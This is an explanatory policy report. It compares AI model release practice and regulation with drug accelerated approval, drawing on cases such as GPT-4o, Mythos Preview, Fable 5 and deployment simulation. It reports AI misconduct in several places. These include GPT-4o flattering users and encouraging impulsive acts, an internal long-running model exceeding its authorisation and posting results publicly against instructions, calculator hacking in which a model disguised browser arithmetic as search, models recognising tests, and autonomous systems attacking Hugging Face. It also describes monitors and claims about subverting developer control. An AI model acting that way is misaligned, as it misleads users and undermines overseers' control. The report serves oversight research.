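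To look for misuse, OpenAI watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate. Most of the people it found discussing misuse of GPT-2 had little technical skill, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. OpenAI found no working code and no large-scale abuse. But this method was best at finding people with little ability to do serious harm. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it could easily miss skilled criminals and governments, and several governments had experimented with such models.

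Only some of these findings required a public release. Researchers at Cornell tested text from the largest version while OpenAI was still withholding it, and OpenAI did much of the detection research itself. But OpenAI could only watch for misuse, and find out what else people would do with the model, once people had it. Early users built tools for completing computer code and correcting grammar, which OpenAI treated as a reason to release more.

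By November, stopping the release would have achieved little, because other organisations had released larger models and students had shown that outsiders could rebuild GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan partly to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. It also couldn't recall any version it had already released, because anyone could download the model and keep a copy.

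The staged release of GPT-2 did influence practice. OpenAI published a generic version of its legal agreement for sharing models with researchers and joined discussions of publication norms, and some other laboratories released their models with similar caution. OpenAI now attributes its treatment of GPT-2 to a view of AI progress it has since abandoned.

The outcome of GPT-2's release can't show whether OpenAI was too cautious. The danger may never have been serious, the delay may have helped people prepare, or the text may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI's reasoning in 2019 gives some support to the last explanation, since the company expected misuse to become more likely as such models wrote more reliably. If that explanation is right, the lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 was weak evidence about later models.

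### GPT-4o and the update that users liked

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

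Users helped to find the fault. VentureBeat (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints, including that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

OpenAI had missed several signs before the launch. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the required checks for a new version didn't include a test for it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users than to the testers, and later said this was "the wrong call".

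The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and it suspects this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It then used similar ratings to judge the result. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their approval makes the model more agreeable, and the extra flattery will look like an improvement in a test based on approval.

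OpenAI used user approval here as a surrogate endpoint for whether the update would serve people well. But it had not planned any equivalent of a confirmatory trial, and it discovered the error because the behaviour was blatant enough for people to complain.

OpenAI could probably have found the fault before releasing the update, by giving the model a few hundred messages from people with bad plans and counting how often it encouraged them. After the rollback, the company said it was adding flattery tests to its launch process. But it needed general use to learn how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

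OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It made these commitments within a week of the rollback. The best evidence that they changed anything would be a list of launches that OpenAI later delayed because of them.

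An update that is rolled back within days can also do a lot of harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to make a damaging decision, 5,000 people would have done so. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in training and testing but didn't estimate how many people had been hurt.

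In the same statement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This points to a harder problem than flattery in a single reply. A model could give answers that all look reasonable and still leave some people more dependent or isolated after six months. Restoring the previous version removed the obvious flattery, but it couldn't show whether that version was free of this more gradual harm.

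### A long-running model that stayed inside the company

The most complete example of learning happened before any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work autonomously for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI first allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised in order to finish a task, behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured.

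OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI then put the model back into some of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI restored limited access.

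No one had posed a question about these particular failures in advance, but the later steps all happened. A finding stopped use of the model and changed how OpenAI tests and supervises models of this kind. OpenAI also judged that the unwanted actions its safeguards still missed were of low severity.

OpenAI sees the case as support for iterative deployment. The case does support starting with limited, monitored use, because no fixed set of tests had produced these failures. It gives much less support to the claim that developers must release models to the public to learn. A public launch would have exposed many more people to the same faults and made pausing access more disruptive. The main argument for public release is that the public uses a model in more ways than a company's own staff do, so some faults will appear only after release.

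Limited use also carried some risk for outsiders. In one case, the model posted its results on a public website, although the user had told it to share them only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own work. Pausing the model couldn't undo these consequences, though they were harmless and even useful.

OpenAI designed the new safeguards after studying the failures and then tested them in situations that had produced those failures, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. The several weeks of renewed use are better evidence. OpenAI reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time, though it can report only what its monitoring detects. It also gives no figures for how many failures it saw or what share the safeguards caught, so other developers would find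 it hard to compare results.

### Mythos Preview in selected hands

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, mainly so that they could repair it before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned with the industry.

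The clearest lesson was that repairing software had become harder than finding its flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, states that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

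Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 (14 percent) had been patched. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. If a model finds 500 flaws a month and maintainers can repair 100, the backlog grows by 400 a month, and a better model makes it grow faster. This is useful knowledge about the institutions around AI that laboratory testing wouldn't have revealed so clearly, but gaining it didn't require general release.

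The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that hardly any of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Some of the secrecy is justified because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Researchers conventionally wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, and the report came out about six weeks after the program began, so the low patching rate was partly due to timing. But the delay also meant that outsiders couldn't check most of the findings when they mattered for deciding what to release next.

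Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was much less clear.

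Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already examined, and its other four reports to the maintainers were false alarms. This is some evidence that earlier tools could already find many of the flaws that Mythos Preview can find.

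Like some cancer trials, Glasswing had no control group. Its partners received a new model and a large budget at the same time, so the number of flaws they found can't be used to measure how much the model contributed. Anthropic could have had an older model search some of the same code with the same budget. The closest comparison in its report comes from Mozilla, which found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. But the code had changed between those versions, and the effort may have changed too.

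Outside testers could answer other questions without a broad release. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. This confirmed that the model was dangerous in principle. In May 2026, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* reported that the early alarm looked exaggerated. But only selected defenders had access, so a quiet month was to be expected and was weak evidence about what attackers would do with the same model.

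### The general release of Fable 5

In its May report, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such models safely. Eighteen days later it released one, Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) quotes a company executive who attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards. Automated filters now redirected requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the filters activated less than 5 percent of the time.

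Anthropic had learned mostly about what defenders could do with the model during the restricted stage. But the decision to release it depended on whether the filters would stop attackers, and vetted partners doing permitted work could provide little evidence about that.

Anthropic gathered most of its evidence on the filters before it released Fable, which was a sensible way to prepare. It tried out new safeguards on a weaker model, Opus 4.7, in what ITPro described as a test that could shape a later Mythos release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government bodies, private firms and its own staff also spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

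Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. It believed the government had learned of a way around the safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only a few minor, known flaws. Fable returned on July 1, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026). Without a published account of the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the order was a quick response to a real weakness or a false alarm.

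*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. In August the company introduced a more precise filter, which cut blocked requests by about 85 percent in its tests. Most ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results then got through, but professional research on subjects such as viruses and toxins remained blocked.

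This order is safer than the usual one. If Anthropic's first filter was too strict, people lost some useful answers for two months, but a filter that was too loose might have given someone dangerous help before the company noticed. Anthropic said it released Fable before the filter was ready because waiting would have delayed the model's benefits in other fields by weeks or months.

Much of the improvement came from rewriting the filter's rules, consulting experts and retraining the filter, all of which Anthropic could have done before release. The 85 percent figure also measures only one kind of error, since a filter that blocked nothing would cut the number of blocked requests by 100 percent. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but it did not report what share got through.

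Other developers limit how much time a restricted stage gives defenders. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, defenders could expect roughly that long before similar abilities became common. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in late June that progress in freely downloadable models had already made the debate over Mythos irrelevant. On either view, the most urgent finding of the restricted stage was the backlog of unrepaired flaws, which more careful testing of Mythos wouldn't have reduced.

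### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which could let developers learn before a release some of what they would otherwise learn after it (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then look for bad behaviour in the new answers.

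OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which covers about 1.3 million conversations, reports that forecasts of a new model's behavior were off by a median factor of 1.5. For example, if OpenAI replays 100,000 messages before release and the new model lies about using a tool in 20 of its answers, the forecast is 20 lies per 100,000 answers. After release, the same graders examine a sample of real conversations. If they find 30 lies per 100,000 answers, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

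Of these cases, this is the closest to having a question set in advance. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at how the model had behaved in public use, though they had changed their method after the model was released. They also published a comparison that didn't come out as they had hoped.

In 12 of 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13, about what guessing would achieve.

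The simulation did less well against a simple guess that the frequency of each kind of misbehaviour wouldn't change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that guess for 11 of the 20 kinds, and it wasn't more accurate overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose frequency had changed a lot, but for only 3 of the other 9. The kinds that change a lot matter more for safety, but a developer can't know before release which those will be. A guess of no change is also bound to do badly on cases selected because they changed.

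The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between conditions in the replay and in the live product. They suspect the main cause was generating the replayed answers through a different software pipeline, which they have since fixed. Without such differences, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, better engineering should remove much of the error.

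A replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better in response. When the researchers asked a model to classify conversations, it labelled about 5 percent of both the real and the replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100 percent of traditional test cases. The replays would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the period, so it is encouraging but limited evidence that replays can find faults nobody was looking for.

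Replaying conversations could largely replace public release as a way to learn about faults like the one in GPT-4o. The model's flattery was common and showed up in single answers, so a few thousand replays would probably have exposed it if the graders had been looking for it. Replays are less likely to expose rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at behaviour that occurs about once in 200,000 messages. A run of one million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. If people held 100 million conversations a day with the released model, that failure would occur about ten times a day.

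The method tests one answer at a time, so it can't detect slow harms, such as changes in a person after months of use, or show how people will behave once a more capable model lets them do new things. It also depends on conversations from earlier releases. Researchers outside OpenAI can use a public collection called WildChat instead, but forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Learning before release is therefore easiest for a company that has already released a similar model.

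A forecast should also be tied to a release decision. OpenAI says that the simulations have informed its decisions, but it doesn't name any release that was delayed because of a simulation. In simulations of coding work before deployment, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI then launched it. That may have been reasonable if the rates were low or the harm was minor. But unless a developer says beforehand what rate would be too high, outsiders can't tell whether any forecast could have stopped the launch.

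### Fast corrections and slow harms

These cases support the companies' claim that they can correct faults much faster than drug regulators do. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update four days after it started the rollout, while the median time from a failed cancer trial to withdrawal was 1.6 years. OpenAI could act quickly because it controlled the model, had the previous version ready and needed no hearing to restore it. Users also lost very little, whereas a patient whose drug is withdrawn may have no other treatment, and the manufacturer may lose its only product.

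The speed of a response also depends on how easy the fault is to see. The FDA was slow to act on drugs whose effects were hard to see in any one patient, while AI developers acted quickly on behaviour that people could recognise on a screen. A fairer comparison would be between the failed cancer drugs and an AI model that gradually worsens its users' judgement or mental health. None of these cases shows a company detecting that kind of harm, let alone acting on it within days.

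The record of fast corrections also includes only faults that someone has noticed. Suppose a model has ten faults. Three show up in single answers, and the developer fixes each within a week. The other seven emerge over a year, and no one studies them. The published record then lists three faults, all fixed within a week, and omits the seven that remain.

Companies sometimes report things that make them look bad. OpenAI, for example, published an account of overruling its own testers and another of losing control of a model's actions inside the company. But these accounts mostly lack results that the developer committed to publish before knowing what they would be. Deployment simulation comes closest, but it covers only behaviour visible in the model's answers.

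Developers already have most of what they need to study slower harms. They run A/B tests, which compare users of a new version with users of the old one, usually to find out which version people prefer. With users' consent, they could assign the two versions at random, keep the groups apart for six months and ask about sleep, loneliness or important decisions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in some serious problem from 1 percent of users to 1.2 percent, such a study would need about 43,000 people in each group. For a product with 500 million weekly users, the two groups together would be less than one user in 5,000. The study would be a good reason for a staged release because, unlike most of the learning in these cases, it would require many people to use the model in ordinary life.

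## Who must study an AI model after release, and who can stop it

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and New York don't require developers to run anything like a confirmatory drug trial. They mostly require companies to write their own safety plans, follow them, and report serious harm. The EU can also order a model off the market, while California and New York can only seek fines under their laws. The nearest equivalent to a confirmatory trial is voluntary. Since the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have been arranging for outside researchers to work inside the companies and check some of their safety claims.

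### What companies must report, and to whom

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for very powerful models. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and controlling parts of a power grid. Suppliers of high-risk systems must keep collecting data on how the systems perform, following a plan the suppliers write themselves. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

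The Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives details, such as how many days a company has to report each kind of incident. Companies that don't sign the code must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

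California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after the governor signed it, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so developers don't yet have to send New York any reports.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who can restrict the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | National authorities | National authorities, including by recall |
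| EU AI Act and code, powerful models | Much the same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code | The AI Office | The Commission, including by recall |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Nobody, under this law |
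| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody, under this law |

The maximum fines also differ widely. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a powerful model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million.

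California's definition of an incident leaves out many events that people would want to know about. It covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The main case that doesn't require actual harm is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

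The limits of this definition mattered in practice in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the attack shook the field. Under SB 53, an attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage meets the definition only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. An AI system could therefore break into another company's computers without anyone having to report it to California.

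Legislators can define a reportable incident differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft's definition didn't require actual harm, so it could have covered near misses, but it left out deception by the model. A better definition would cover both, because regulators need to hear early about a deceptive model that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

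The public will see little of what companies report. California keeps individual reports out of its public records, and its Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries each year, starting in January 2027. Some secrecy makes companies more willing to report and keeps useful details from attackers. But researchers could work out how late the drug trials were only because the FDA publishes its approval letters, which include deadlines and company names. Outsiders won't be able to tell from California's summaries whether a particular developer reported on time.

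### Reporting harm and testing a claim

Officials can learn from an incident report that something went wrong, but they can't use it to determine whether a developer's safety claim was true, because a claim can be false for a long time without an incident occurring.

Suppose a developer claims that its filter lets through 1 percent of dangerous biology requests, but the real figure is 5 percent. People send 10,000 such requests in a year, and one in 100,000 of those that get through leads to a harm serious enough to report. The expected number of incidents that year is 0.005, compared with 0.001 if the claim were true. Either way, the year will almost certainly pass without a report. If outside experts instead send the model 1,000 new dangerous requests, about 50 will get through instead of about 10, so they will know within days that the claim is false.

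A drug-style postmarketing requirement for this filter could fit on a page. It would state the claim, require an outside team to send 1,000 new requests within 90 days of release, and require the developer to block the whole subject if more than 25 got through. A filter that stopped 99 percent of requests would almost never fail this test, and one that stopped 95 percent almost always would. The developer should also run the test before release, but repeating it afterwards is worthwhile because people will have found new ways around the filter.

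None of the four sets of rules contains a requirement like this; they leave the question to the company. Under the EU code, the developer defines in advance what level of risk it will accept and promises to restrict or withdraw a model that exceeds it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds they set themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around companies adopting and publishing their own safety frameworks.

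These rules also leave most of the study design to the company. The AI Act requires testing that reflects the state of the art but doesn't prescribe a particular study. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but a developer that used none can say so. The deadlines are for paperwork. The code generally calls for an updated report on a developer's most capable models every six months, and SB 53 calls for a yearly review of the framework. A developer could meet all these deadlines without answering any particular question about its model.

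The EU's powers come closest to FDA's. The European Commission can test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents don't show whether the company is complying or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Commission has to decide to begin an evaluation, whereas FDA must set the conditions of a confirmatory trial by the day of approval. A recall would also do little about a model that people have already downloaded, such as GPT-2.

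SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. In principle, this lets the state act against a safety claim before anyone is hurt. But the state's lawyers would need evidence about the model, and the law doesn't give them the power to test it.

### Researchers inside the companies

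Outsiders used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

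In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

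Three weeks later, METR published two assessments of Anthropic under terms that allowed much wider redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to describe how the redactions affected them, but readers mostly couldn't check the reasons for those conclusions.

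The second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is a good example of an outsider testing a safety claim. METR examined what Anthropic had written about the danger of AI taking over AI research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. No incident report would have contained that finding, because nothing had gone wrong.

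METR can't make Anthropic act on such a finding. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties, and its willingness to question the threshold is some evidence that they haven't silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but a bank examiner works for a government that can penalise the bank.

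An AI company that chooses who tests its models can also refuse a tester. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let a British AI safety institute test its latest model. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a drug company can't decline the FDA's review and still sell its drug.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's work is the closest to a postmarketing requirement, because it starts from claims that could turn out to be false. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four of them:

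- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, the developers would be able to detect it.

A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The study has a question and a rough timetable, but the terms Apollo has described don't oblige OpenAI to pause or change anything if Apollo finds that the third claim is false.

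OpenAI also keeps considerable control over what the public learns. It can ask assessors to delay publication and to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo's terms, however, rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish an engineer's claim that managers ignored a warning, for example, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

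The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are tighter in some ways. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. The terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it couldn't have told the public about the long-running model that went beyond its users' instructions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

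Other researchers think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

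Even limited access can produce findings that matter outside the company. NPR reports that METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. If a law follows, outside scrutiny will have changed a rule even though no contract required that change.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the US Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

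| Proposal | Who would test models | What a developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | To meet safety standards the government sets |

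The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 had sponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would have overridden new state laws on the same subjects, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, and the Republican co-leader has not formally joined it.

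MONITOR is the most like drug approval, since a developer would need permission before release. Its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it. But permission to release a model doesn't by itself oblige anyone to check later whether the decision was right. To produce much learning, an AI licence would have to come with a required study, as accelerated approval does.

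The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover cases like OpenAI's long-running model. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Regulators could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities, and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

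The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If a model with Mythos Preview's estimated seven-month lead came out on the day the bill passed, its abilities would have been ordinary for about 11 months when the main rules began.

The federal government is already acting without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. A White House task force has also given developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

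### Whether officials should be able to stop a model

The best argument for letting an outside body stop a model is that the company has strong reasons to continue. It earns money from the model, writes the thresholds, and decides whether the model has crossed them. An outside assessor can expose a bad decision but can't reverse it. The FDA can withdraw an approval itself, which is probably one reason drug companies mostly gave up failed cancer indications when asked.

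FDA often left that power unused for years. A power to stop AI models will probably also go unused unless the law specifies what result should trigger it and how soon officials must decide.

The most serious objection to these laws is that the government may lack the expertise to carry them out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework, warns that a required review is only as strong as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The institute adds that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues instead that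 AI moves faster than any law can, and that competing verifiers who answer for real-world results would keep up better. That depends on who chooses and pays the verifiers, because a developer that can choose among them may prefer the least demanding.

Reviewers' capacity also largely determines how much a review would slow access to useful models. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year and every review takes a month. If the reviewers keep up, each release comes a month later than it otherwise would, but progress doesn't slow any further. If they can finish only 20 of the 30 reviews each year, ten models will be waiting after one year, and a newly submitted model will wait about six months. An understaffed regulator would face pressure either to approve models carelessly or to hold back good ones.

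Conflicting rules add to the cost. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing, and wants a federal law to replace them. Under the three current proposals, a developer might have to report one incident in Washington, California, New York and Brussels, under four definitions. But replacing state laws with something weaker also does harm. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would have overridden state AI laws. A common reporting form that every regulator accepted would remove much of the paperwork without settling whether federal law should replace state laws.

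Companies also have a good reason to limit who sees a model's inner workings and to have those people work on the company's own secure computers, because thieves can target anyone with deep access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a much weaker reason to hide a safety test's conclusion, or the fact that a model failed.

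A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government can already force a model off the market within days, as it did in June when it ordered Fable 5 offline. Officials didn't publish their evidence in that case, so other developers couldn't tell which weakness to look for in their own models. An emergency law could let officials shut down a model first but require them to publish their reasons within, say, 60 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

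## When early release gains more than it costs, for drugs and for AI

Early release is worthwhile when the benefit of getting a good product sooner outweighs the harm a bad one does before somebody removes it. A short formula shows what this depends on, and why early release can be right for a cancer drug but wrong for an AI model that anyone can download.

### A formula for the trade-off

Suppose a regulator has two choices. It can release a product now and study it in use, or study it first and release it only if it turns out to be good. A good product ends up on sale either way, so early release adds the benefits of the years that would have gone into waiting. A bad product never goes on sale if the regulator waits, but early release exposes people to it until the answer arrives and somebody acts. The expected gain from early release is therefore:

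p·B·N·Tw − (1 − p)·H·N·(Tr + D) − (1 − p)·K

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the product is good | 0.6 |
| B | Yearly benefit per user if it is good | 0.2 life years |
| H | Yearly harm per user if it is bad | 0.1 life years |
| N | Number of users | 10,000 |
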